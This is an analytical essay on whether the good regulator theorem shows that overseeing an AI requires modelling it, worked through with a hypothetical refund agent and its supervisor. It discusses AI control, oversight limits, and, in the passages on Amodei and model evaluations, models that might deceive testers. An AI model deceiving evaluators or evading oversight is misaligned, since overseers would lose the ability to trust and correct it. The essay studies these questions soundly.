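# Whether Effective AI Oversight Requires a Model of the Overseen System

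## The claim that an overseer must model the AI

The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) asked in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* whether anyone who controls a complicated system has to model it. Engineers had treated modelling as one method among several. Conant and Ashby proved that, under certain conditions, the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. They thought this moved model-making "from optional to compulsory".

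Conant and Ashby thought their good regulator theorem would be useful in designing air traffic control and in studying the brain. A designer of air traffic control could start by building a model without fearing that the work would prove useless. Neurophysiologists could look for a model of the environment inside the brain, since the brain regulates its owner's survival. AI researchers who use the theorem often put the AI in the brain's place and ask whether it must contain a model of the world around it.

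A newer use turns this round. The AI becomes the system, and the regulator is whoever oversees it: a company that runs a customer-service agent, a government inspector, or a second program that screens the first one's actions. If the theorem holds there, nobody can oversee an AI well without a model of it. From there it is a short way to the view that oversight has to wait for research into what goes on inside AI systems. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

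1. Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
2. An overseer is a regulator, and the AI is the system it regulates.
3. The model the overseer needs is a model of the AI's internal workings.
4. So effective oversight needs interpretability, the research that tries to explain an AI's behaviour from its internal computations.

Each of the argument's four steps can fail independently, and for a different reason. The theorem is relevant only to the first step. The other three are claims about AI and the people who oversee it.

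### Regulators, variables and entropy

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome within bounds, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower. Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three variables. S is the state of the thing being regulated, which at an airport includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. R is what the regulator does, such as the instructions the tower sends. Z is the outcome that S and R produce together, such as a safe landing or a collision.

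To rank regulators they needed a measure of success, and they chose the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures, in bits, how widely probability spreads over a variable's possible values:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322) because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Entropy also applies to outcomes that people can sort into types but not put numbers on, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. A regulator is optimal when no other regulator gives a lower H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes.

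The theorem concludes that, for the simplest of these optimal regulators, R is a function of S, meaning a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. "Clear the aircraft with the least fuel to land next" is roughly such a rule, because once the tower knows how much fuel each aircraft has, only one instruction follows. In the theorem, "model" means only a rule of this kind.

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper claims much more than the theorem proves. In their comments on the proof, they concede that some optimal regulators are not models, adding only that these are "all unnecessarily complex". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online guide to the proof, criticizes the paper's "misleading claims", and John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls its notion of a model "rather silly". The gap between title and theorem matters for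 the argument about AI because real overseers are tired, underfunded and burdened with procedure, and the proof doesn't cover an overseer who is merely good, or one who is optimal but more complicated than necessary.

### What counts as overseeing

For this argument, an overseer is a person, institution or program that observes an AI system, judges what it does and can intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on cybernetics to define a control loop in nearly the same way, as sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated in that order. It applies this definition to companies and governments as well as thermostats. Legal writing describes similar requirements for overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires that people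 can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which is hard to arrange when agents work at superhuman speed and scale.

That likeness is the best reason to accept that an overseer is a regulator, but it applies only to some overseers. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, use "supervision" to cover both, and warn that legal requirements for "human oversight" may codify vague or inconsistent readings of these terms. The distinction matters here because a researcher who publishes a careful study of a chatbot that its maker has already withdrawn observes and judges the chatbot without regulating it.

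### Behaviour and internals

If an overseer does need a model of the AI, it could be a behavioural model or an internal one. A behavioural model describes what the AI will do in different situations and is built from its inputs and outputs. An internal model describes the computations that produce the behaviour. For example, if a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds, a behavioural model might include the fact that the agent approves nearly any claim if the customer mentions a lawyer. An internal model would identify what inside the network registers the mention of a lawyer and how that changes the decision.

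The two call for different kinds of access. An overseer with black-box access sees only the AI's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the values the network computes for a particular input. Interpretability research of the kind at issue here needs white-box access, which a company that rents a model from its developer over the internet usually doesn't have.

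The theorem does not favour a model of the AI's internal workings. In the airport example, S covers where the planes are and how much fuel they carry, but not how their engines work. Conant and Ashby also considered several mathematical definitions of similarity between machines. By their own account, the one behind their theorem is essentially their definition for black boxes, which matches inputs and outputs and ignores internal states. Anyone who wants the overseer's model to cover the AI's internal workings therefore needs another reason. The obvious candidate is that an AI's behaviour under observation may be a poor guide to its behaviour at other times, so that the outputs leave out something the overseer has to know. That could well be true, but it is a claim about AI systems and needs evidence about them.

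The last step, from internals to interpretability, does not follow automatically. People can model the internals of some programs without interpretability. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can verify from its source code. Training produces the inner workings of large neural networks, and no programmer wrote them down, so interpretability is the natural place to look for an account of them. But needing such an account does not show that anyone can get one. If the first three steps were sound and interpretability failed, it would follow that people cannot oversee these systems at all.

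### Who uses which steps

Most writers who cite the theorem in discussing AI start from a looser version of it, in which "the simplest optimal regulator" has become something like "any decent regulator". Chin and colleagues attribute to the theorem the claim that, to make good decisions, a decision-maker must have "a good *model* of the environment being manipulated", one that captures all the features necessary for control. This version drops the condition that the regulator be both optimal and simplest, and its regulator *has* a model, whereas in the theorem the regulator *is* one. A thermostat switches as a function of the room's temperature whether or not anything in the device describes the room. Having a model that one can consult to work out the effects of an action is a much stronger condition, and the 1970 proof does not address it.

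The loose version may still be a fair rule of thumb, since people who understand a thing tend to manage it better. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point to the many systems in artificial-life research that perform tasks with "apparently no model in sight". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks, partly because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

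Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the theorem to argue that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It is one of many impossibility results he cites from other fields. He reasons that control theory applies directly even to superintelligence because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate external regulator. He then quotes the theorem's abstract and a later restatement about "every effective regulator", and concludes that "people can't model superintelligent systems, which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control". The 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the passage almost word for word.

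Yampolskiy accepts that a regulator must model its system and that the overseer is a regulator, but he concludes that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. His argument does not involve interpretability. It depends on the premise that people cannot model a superintelligence, for which he offers no separate argument in this passage. Whether the premise is true depends on how much a model must contain, and the theorem requires very little. Yampolskiy also relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator can keep an outcome within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces.

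*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a scheme for governing the AI agents that companies run today, drawing on cybernetics and other older disciplines. It derives from the theorem a requirement that "the oversight system must contain a model of the agents it regulates". In practice, this means a summary of behaviour. When an agent strays, the human supervisor should receive its intended task, a score for how far it has deviated, a proposed remedy and a link to the full record, instead of a raw log of everything it did.

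This advice is sensible even without Conant and Ashby's theorem. Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with three studies, which cover documented agent failures, the tools on the market, and the maturity of companies' deployments. None of them compares supervisors with and without a behavioural model, so the requirement rests on the theorem and common sense. It also falls well short of requiring interpretability, since supervisors could meet it without examining the AI's weights.

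Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, is the most careful of the group. He examines what a log of an AI agent's actions can prove, for example whether protected data left a company's systems or whether a human could have stepped in. He says the theorem applies only to a supervisor that "senses, decides, and can affect future states", which excludes anyone who only evaluates afterwards. He adds that the theorem supports the need for a model but does not specify what the model should contain. He argues separately that the record must show which legal category an event belongs to and how it connects to other events. A log entry showing that the agent sent a file does not show whether the file held protected data. Here too the overseer needs to know about events outside the network.

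Janssen does not claim to be the first to apply the theorem to the overseer instead of the AI. He credits a related argument, on the scale of whole civilisations, to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre defines meaningful human control by five properties: comprehensibility, the ability to modify the AI's goals, boundaries on its behaviour, the power to override its decisions, and emergency shutdown. He argues that people could not keep these over a superintelligence, even a perfectly aligned one, because it would exceed them in speed and complexity. He compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of the company, and whose model of the firm might therefore be excellent but out of date. Aguirre does leave one technical path open, which is to build formally verified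 systems, whose properties their builders have proved mathematically. People would understand such an AI because of how they built it, and would have less need to decipher it afterwards.

The closest thing to a full statement of the argument is an online forum post, *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* The "gooder" theorem is Wentworth's stronger successor to the original. The post treats an AI evaluation, a test that returns "pass" or "fail", as a regulator. As tests move from arithmetic to questions such as whether an AI is honest, evaluators end up building a partial model of the agent and face many of the same difficulties as interpretability researchers. For example, if a model lies in a test, it is hard to tell whether it intends to deceive or has understood that it ought to lie in this test. The post describes interpretability as something evaluators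 could add if it improves, not as a precondition. One reply doubts that the theorem is relevant, arguing that hidden traits are hard to measure in every science and that the remedy is to measure simple things and validate them extensively. That seems right, as the difficulty with the lying model is real but doesn't depend on any theorem about regulators.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known plea for interpretability. It does not draw on cybernetics or mention Conant, Ashby or their theorem. Amodei starts from the opacity of modern AI. An ordinary program does something because a programmer told it to, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Developers therefore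 struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

His strongest point concerns deceit. Developers test for it by interacting with the model, but a deceitful model could mislead them during the test. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may yield something useful but which nobody would rely on. He would like an equivalent of a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power. He wants developers to keep it as an independent check, because the scan would stop being evidence if they trained models to do well on it.

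This gives the missing reason for moving from "a model" to "a model of the internals". Amodei's claim is also more modest than the one in the four-step argument. He thinks interpretability would make many risks much easier to address, and that it would be "basically unacceptable" to remain ignorant of how very powerful systems work, but he does not hold that oversight is impossible without interpretability. In a footnote he lists things that people understand, and sometimes control, "at the level of principles but not in detail", such as economies. His case does not depend on the theorem, only on how far behavioural tests can be trusted and how well the scans work, and experiments can test both.

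## What Conant and Ashby proved

Unlike Amodei's case, the four-step argument needs the good regulator theorem, because its first step is the title of the 1970 paper.

When Conant and Ashby wrote the paper, engineers and scientists were already modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, had found that regulation is closely tied to the information a regulator shares with the system it works against. Conant and Ashby then asked whether modelling was necessary for regulation, and warned in the introduction that their title needs some qualifications.

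Conant and Ashby's paper had over 1,700 citations by 2024, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for a volume of foundational papers in complexity science, Crutchfield treats current research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics. Conant and Ashby's notation is hard to follow, but their proof needs only a little probability.

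### Regulation as a game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had already described regulation as a game between two players, D (the source of disturbance) and R (the regulator). D picks a row in a table of letters, R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome. R wins if the letter is an *a*. The table represents the part of the world that the regulator can't change, which determines the outcome of each response to each disturbance.

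Conant and Ashby used the same game but renamed its parts. The state of the system, S, determines the row, and the regulator's response, R, determines the column. A function ψ (psi) replaces the table and gives the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S).

An overseer fits the same layout. Take the company that uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and suppose that a supervisor sees each action before it takes effect. A routine action sends the right refund to the right customer. A faulty one gets the amount wrong, and a harmful one sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. The supervisor can pass the action, correct it or block it. Correcting means fixing the amount, which changes nothing in a routine action and doesn't help with a harmful one. With some invented probabilities, the table looks like this:

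| The AI's action | Probability | Pass | Correct | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | done | done | not done |
| Faulty | 0.08 | damage | done | not done |
| Harmful | 0.02 | damage | damage | not done |

Conant and Ashby take ψ and p(S), the probabilities of the states, as given, so the regulator cannot change how often each state occurs. Regulators differ only in p(R|S), the probability of each response in each state. A regulator's responses can be random. For example, a supervisor might pass half of the faulty actions, chosen at random, and correct the rest.

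Once p(S) and p(R|S) are known, so are the probabilities of the outcomes:

$$p(z) = \sum_{(r,s):\ \psi(r,s)=z} p(s)\,p(r\mid s)$$

The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the table cells that contain it. For example, a supervisor who passes routine actions, corrects faulty ones and blocks harmful ones gets "done" with probability 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98 and "not done" with probability 0.02. The entropy of those outcomes is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644, or 0.141 bits.

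Conant and Ashby considered other measures of success before they settled on entropy. The first was a definition from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which starts with a list of good events. In their example, a hunter shooting at a pheasant regulates well if the shot hits the bird every time, whatever the bird's angle or the wind's direction. When outcomes are numbers, a regulator can also aim to minimize their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, whereas entropy doesn't require numbers. Conant and Ashby thought root mean square and entropy would usually agree, since a perfectly constant outcome gets the best possible score on both, though they conceded that mathematicians could construct exceptions. But entropy, unlike Sommerhoff's definition, doesn't use a list of good events, and the overseer table shows how much difference that makes.

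### The lemma

Most of the proof is a lemma about regulators that respond to the same state in different ways. The lemma is that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy, all the responses it ever gives to a particular state lead to the same outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator responds to some state s sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these responses lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let a and b be the total probabilities of z₁ and z₂ across all states, with the outcomes labeled so that a ≥ b.

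Now alter the regulator a little, so that in state s it gives r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often. This moves a small amount of probability, Δ, from z₂ to z₁. State s occurs as often as before, and every other outcome keeps its probability, so only two terms of the entropy change:

$$-(a+\Delta)\log_2(a+\Delta)\;-\;(b-\Delta)\log_2(b-\Delta)$$

As Δ grows, this sum changes at the rate

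$$\log_2\frac{b-\Delta}{a+\Delta}$$

which is negative for every Δ above zero, because b − Δ is then smaller than a + Δ. The altered regulator therefore has a lower outcome entropy than the original. But the original was supposed to have the lowest entropy possible, so no such regulator exists.

Conant and Ashby leave out the calculus and appeal to a known property of entropy, that any change making two probabilities more nearly equal increases it. Shannon listed this property in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) among the reasons for accepting entropy as a measure of uncertainty. The lemma uses the reverse, that making two probabilities less equal lowers the entropy. It also covers the case where a and b are equally likely. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the regulator can then favour either outcome, because the one it favours becomes the likelier.

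Suppose the refund supervisor passes routine actions, blocks harmful ones, and corrects only half of the faulty ones, passing the rest. The outcomes are then "done" with probability 0.94, "damage" with 0.04 and "not done" with 0.02, and their entropy is 0.383 bits. Correcting every faulty action lowers the entropy to 0.141 bits. Passing every faulty action raises it to 0.541 bits, because "damage" becomes more common while "done" remains by far the most likely outcome.

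Shannon's work also explains where the extra bits come from. He required that when a choice has two stages, its entropy equal the entropy of the first stage plus the entropy of the second, weighted by how often the second stage happens. Here the first stage is whether the action was blocked, and the second, if it wasn't, is whether it ended in "done" or "damage". The second stage adds about 0.24 of the indecisive supervisor's 0.38 bits. It adds none for a supervisor who always corrects faulty actions.

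By the lemma's reasoning, faulty actions should be corrected because nine actions in ten already end in "done", and making the faulty ones end the same way makes the outcome more predictable. This reasoning doesn't depend on damage being bad. If most actions already ended in damage, it would support letting the faulty ones through.

It follows that with an optimal regulator, the outcome Z is a function of the system's state S, so each state leads to only one outcome.

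### From the lemma to the theorem

The lemma alone does not show that the response is a function of the state, because a regulator can still vary its response to the same state when the outcome stays the same. For example, a supervisor could toss a coin for each routine action and pass the action if the coin lands heads or correct it if it lands tails. Both responses lead to "done", so the coin does not change the probabilities of the outcomes or their entropy.

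Conant and Ashby remove this leftover randomness by choosing, for each state, any one of the optimal regulator's responses to it and giving that response every time. By the lemma, this changes neither the outcome in that state nor the entropy. Each state now has exactly one response, so p(R|S) consists entirely of ones and zeros. This defines a function from S to R, which they call h. They regard this optimal regulator as the simplest "in an obvious sense", and their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds as R = h(S).

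"Simplest" has a narrow meaning here. Conant and Ashby never define a measure of complexity. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 follow-up by the same writer as the *Straightforward Explanation*, takes "unnecessary complexity" to mean unnecessary randomness. By that standard, a rulebook with ten thousand entries is as simple as one with a single entry if neither uses randomness. The theorem also doesn't determine which of several equally good rulebooks to use.

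The theorem's conclusion was already a rule in Ashby's 1956 game. R had to specify "one and only one move" for each move of D, because nobody can make two moves at once. Later in the same chapter, Ashby derives a lower limit on the entropy of the outcomes and finds that it is lowest when R is "a determinate function of D". In 1970 Conant and Ashby dropped the rule, letting the regulator randomise, and proved that randomising never helps.

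The proof shows that any optimal regulator can be converted into a deterministic one that does equally well, but not that the original was deterministic. Virgo and colleagues therefore conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms".

### The best overseer blocks everything

With three responses to each of three kinds of action, there are 27 deterministic rules the supervisor could follow. Four of them are enough to show how the theorem applies:

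| Rule | Done | Damage | Not done | Entropy of outcomes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass routine, correct faulty, block harmful | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.141 |
| Correct everything | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Pass everything | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense is the one that minimizes the entropy of outcomes, and here that is the supervisor who blocks everything. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. A routine action can't end in "damage" and a harmful one can't end in "done", so "not done" is the only outcome that all three kinds of action can share, and only blocking everything makes it certain.

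The invented probabilities don't affect this result. If only one action in a million were harmful, the supervisor who passes, corrects and blocks as appropriate would have an outcome entropy of about 0.00002 bits. That is more than zero, so blocking everything would still be optimal.

No company would want this supervisor, because no customer would ever get a refund and the company could achieve the same by switching the agent off. Entropy is also the same for the first two rules in the table, although under one of them a customer's bank details go to a stranger in one action out of fifty, and under the other they never do. H(Z) depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so swapping the labels "damage" and "done" throughout would not change any figure in the last column.

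Writers on the theorem know about this weakness. The *Straightforward Explanation* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, and suggests treating low entropy as a necessary or desirable condition for good regulation, but not a sufficient one. The refund supervisor example shows that low entropy isn't necessary either, because the sensible rule has a higher outcome entropy than the useless one. The theorem also doesn't apply to the sensible supervisor, who isn't optimal in the theorem's sense.

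Sommerhoff's list of good events would have helped a little. If the company counts both "done" and "not done" as acceptable, the sensible supervisor succeeds and the supervisor who corrects everything fails. But a supervisor who blocks everything would also succeed. To rank the sensible rule first, the company would need to score the outcomes by how much it values each one.

The "block" column has the same outcome in every row, which could make the example look rigged. When Ashby derived the basic form of his law of requisite variety in 1956, he excluded every table in which a column repeats an outcome, because such tables make R's game "too easy to be of interest". If one response works against several of D's moves, R doesn't have to pay much attention to what D does. But the 1970 theorem has no such restriction. Such a restriction would matter for an overseer, because anyone who can switch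 an AI off has a column like this one, or something close to it.

### What Conant and Ashby left open

Several optimal regulators might have the same minimal entropy but different probabilities for the outcomes. Conant and Ashby assumed, purely for convenience, that this doesn't happen, and said that allowing for it would complicate the proof "without affecting it in any essential way".

A change to one cell of the refund table shows why they were right about that. Suppose that blocking a routine action results in a complaint, which is a fourth outcome. Blocking everything now leads to "complaint" with probability 0.90 and "not done" with probability 0.10, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The minimum is now 0.141 bits, and two of the rules above achieve it: the sensible one, and correcting everything. One leaves a 0.02 probability of "not done" and the other a 0.02 probability of "damage",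 so the best distribution of outcomes is no longer unique. But a supervisor who randomises between the two, by blocking half of the harmful actions and correcting the other half, has an entropy of 0.161 bits, which is worse than following either rule consistently. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the uniqueness assumption, and the original proof doesn't rely on it either, because the lemma applies to each optimal regulator separately.

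After the proof, Conant and Ashby point out that anyone looking for the best regulator only has to search among the functions from S to R. For the refund supervisor, this leaves 27 rules instead of an unlimited number of ways to mix responses, and a person could check all 27 in an afternoon.

The proof doesn't mention the inputs to the regulator R or the system S, so Conant and Ashby hold that the theorem applies both to regulators that sense a disturbance directly and to those that learn of it only through its effect on the system, though they consider the second kind inferior. However, p(R|S) allows the response to depend on the exact state of the system, which in AI oversight assumes that the supervisor can always tell a harmful action from a routine one.

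Conant and Ashby's last comment relaxes the assumption that p(S) is constant. If the probabilities change slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which they are roughly steady, and the function h changes from one period to the next. In the refund table with complaints, suppose the agent deteriorates until 90% of its actions are harmful, 8% are faulty and 2% are routine. The optimal supervisor then blocks faulty actions along with harmful ones instead of correcting them, which brings the entropy back to 0.141 bits. Passing every action would give the same entropy, although 98% of actions would then end in damage.

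In the paper's closing discussion, Conant and Ashby go well beyond these comments. They write that success in regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built", whether somebody designed it or it developed as the regulator improved. They add, more bluntly, that there can no longer be any question whether the brain models its environment. The proof supports neither claim, because a function from S to R may give the same response to every state. The supervisor who blocks everything follows such a function and is optimal, but never has to look at what the AI was about to do.

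## How little the theorem's "model" requires

In the theorem's sense, the supervisor who blocks everything is a model of the AI, so the argument's first step, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, is worth re-examining. Readers of the proof have objected to the words "every", "model" and "good" in that claim, and to its unstated assumption that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly.

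### "Every" good regulator

Conant and Ashby's paper makes its claim in three strengths. The title covers every good regulator. The abstract covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, but says that these "must be isomorphic with the system", which in the usual mathematical sense would require a separate response for each state. The theorem establishes only that a mapping relates the simplest optimal regulator's responses to the states, and a mapping can give many states the same response. The supervisor who blocks everything has one response for three kinds of action, so the theorem is true of this supervisor and the abstract, read in the usual sense, is false.

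Even mathematicians had trouble working out what the paper claims. John Baez got stuck on its notation and in 2016 published a blog post with his own guess at the core of the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the post quite good, but more an attempt to decipher the paper than an explanation of it.

Virgo and colleagues credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing earlier that the proof falls short of the title. Thobani makes the same point in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). So if a company already has an excellent overseer for its AI agent, the theorem does not imply that this overseer follows a fixed rule.

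Conant and Ashby answered that the exceptions are unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts this too, because a regulator without any randomness could take more work to design than one with some. Suppose two people share the job of checking refunds, and each action goes to whoever is free. One passes routine actions and the other "corrects" them without changing anything, so the response to a routine action looks random from outside. To remove the randomness, the company would have to write a manual and train both people to follow it, and customers would notice no difference. By Conant and Ashby's standard, the company with the manual would still have the simpler regulator.

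### What counts as a model

Under the theorem's definition, a regulator can be a model even if it only copies the system's state or ignores it entirely. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a regulator that returns the system's state, however complex, unchanged as its response. A program that copied each of an AI agent's actions into a log would be a model of those actions in this sense, though nobody would say it understood them.

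Thobani describes a regulator of the opposite kind. A golfer is putting, the system's state is the hole's position, and the response is the putter's angle, which can be anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls in at any of these angles. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. It is optimal, and its response is a constant function of the hole's position, but nobody could learn anything about the hole by looking at the putter.

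Thobani's paper, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, mainly criticizes the Internal Model Principle, a later and stricter result from control theory that is related to the theorem, but it faults both for defining a model too permissively. Thobani cites several works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that present one or both as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model. In one of them, from 2013, Seligman, Railton and two co-authors mean a model that can form expectations and simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function from states to responses. AI writers who use the looser version of the theorem also move from this minimal sense of "model" to a richer one.

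For Thobani, a real model must make predictions that represent things in the system and that an agent can use to guide its actions. The supervisor who blocks everything makes no such predictions. A refund supervisor would have a model of the AI in this sense if she expected it to approve a doubtful claim because the customer had mentioned a lawyer, and therefore checked that claim more closely.

A more charitable reading of the definition is that a regulator models a system to the extent that its responses carry information about the system's state. *A Straightforward Explanation* accepts that responses sometimes do carry this information. If every state has its own response, anyone who sees the response can tell what the state was. In the refund example, the three kinds of action have an entropy of 0.541 bits. A colleague who watched a supervisor pass the routine actions, correct the faulty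 ones and block the harmful ones would learn all 0.541 bits. If the supervisor corrected both routine and faulty actions and blocked only the harmful ones, the colleague would learn 0.141 bits. If the supervisor blocked everything, the colleague would learn nothing. On this reading, being a model is a matter of degree, and the theorem sets no minimum.

Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and other things. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights to a subway map on which only the connections are right. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might seem enough to make "practically any assertion one likes" true, including their own title. They still thought their chosen definition covered a case "sufficiently a whole to be worth special statement".

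The theorem's definition of a model would allow a subway map that merged all the stations into a single dot. Weak definitions are defensible in general, since an ordinary subway map leaves out distances and directions and is still the right model for a passenger who has to change trains. Conant and Ashby say the modelling is stronger when the regulator and the system receive the same input. Their condition for that case is that the regulator's response to each input equals h applied to the system's response, which can still hold if h always gives the same answer.

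The most generous reading in *A Straightforward Explanation* is that responding as a function of the state is necessary but not sufficient for modelling a system in the ordinary sense. One reader of the guide asked whether this could really be the whole theorem, since it had nothing to do with modelling and was too obviously true to be interesting. The writer agreed that it had nothing to do with modelling and was not very interesting.

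Crutchfield is kinder to the paper. He rereads it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. On that reading, the paper deserves credit for raising a question that later theory can answer better. That is fair as history, but it doesn't strengthen the conclusion of the 1970 proof. Crutchfield also writes that the main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction, mechanistic understanding and design are inherently difficult. If he is right, overseers have a practical reason to find out how little prediction they need.

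### A better measure of success

The thermostat that holds a room at 350°F comes from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. Thobani reports a possible defence of the entropy measure against such examples, suggested by a reviewer of his paper. Conant and Ashby may have believed that the hard part of regulation is confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where the range lies is just a matter of choice. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues similarly in reply to a critic. A thermostat could average 25°C by letting the room take any temperature between −25°C and 75°C with equal probability, but a better one would keep it close to 25°C.

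This works for thermostats because an owner whose thermostat reliably holds 350°F can turn it down, and it will then reliably hold a lower temperature. The refund supervisor can't make the outcome certain first and then improve it, because "not done" is the only outcome she can guarantee for all three kinds of action.

Wentworth's repair is to replace entropy with expected utility. Somebody gives each outcome a score for how good or bad it is, and the regulator tries to achieve the highest average score. Suppose the company scores a completed refund at 1, a refund not done at 0, and damage at −100. Five of the supervisor's possible rules then compare like this:

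| Rule | Done | Not done | Damage | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass routine, correct faulty, block harmful | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Correct routine and faulty, block harmful | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Block everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct everything | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | −1.02 |
| Pass everything | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | −9.10 |

The sensible rule now does best, and blocking everything does better only than the rules that let damage through. No rule can do better than 0.98, because a harmful action never ends in "done".

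Entropy can produce the same ranking if the company describes its outcomes in a peculiar way. Suppose it tosses fair coins after each action and counts the results as part of the outcome, with no tosses for "done", one for "not done" and 101 for "damage". Each toss adds one bit of entropy. Blocking everything then has an entropy of 1 bit, correcting everything 2.161 bits, and the sensible rule 0.161 bits, the lowest of all 27 rules. So Conant and Ashby's choice of entropy was less restrictive than it looks. But to choose the number of tosses, the company first had to decide that damage is a hundred times as bad as a completed refund is good, a judgment the theorem does not supply.

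### Regulators that cannot see everything

Conant and Ashby's paper describes a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but in their proof it can respond to the exact state of the system. Wentworth complains that they replaced one problem with another without mentioning that the two are not equivalent.

People who oversee AI seldom have that kind of access. A reader of *A Straightforward Explanation* who was researching AI regulation in the European Union applied the theorem to it, treating the European Commission and its AI Office as the regulator and the AI industry as the system. The reader found that the regulator's knowledge was partial, because it relies on companies' self-assessments, late, because laws take years to draft while breakthroughs come monthly, and filtered through lobbying and industrial policy. The reader concluded that such a regulator would probably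 always fail to be "good" in Conant and Ashby's sense.

That conclusion compares the Commission with a regulator that sees everything, and a fairer comparison would be with the best that anyone could do on the same information. This is what Wentworth's other repair makes possible. He gives the regulator an input X, which is whatever it can observe, in place of S. If X is enough to work out S exactly, the original proof goes through unchanged. If it isn't, the regulator is left with a posterior, meaning the probability of each state given the observation. The best response to an observation x is then the one with the highest expected utility under those probabilities:

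$$r^*(x)=\arg\max_r \sum_s p(s\mid x)\,u(\psi(r,s))$$

The observation x appears in this formula only through p(s|x), so two observations that lead to the same posterior give the regulator the same problem. A regulator that responded to them differently would add variation for no benefit. Wentworth therefore concludes that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the posterior.

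In the refund example, let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given what the supervisor can see. Correcting the action yields 1 if it isn't harmful and −100 if it is, so the expected utility is (1 − q) − 100q. Blocking always yields 0, and passing never does better than correcting. The supervisor should therefore correct the action if q is below 1/101 (just under 1%) and block it otherwise. A supervisor who sees nothing knows only that 2% of actions are harmful, which is above the threshold, so she should block everything.

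Now suppose that a filter flags outgoing messages that contain account numbers, and that it flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of the others (these figures are also invented). About 27% of flagged actions and 0.2% of unflagged ones are then harmful. The best rule is to block the flagged actions and correct the rest, for an expected utility of 0.73 per action. If the filter caught only half of the harmful actions, about 1.1% of the unflagged ones would be harmful. That is slightly over the threshold, so the supervisor would have to go back to blocking everything, and the filter would be useless to her. The quality of the oversight depends heavily on how well the supervisor can tell harmful actions from the rest, even though her rule is simple.

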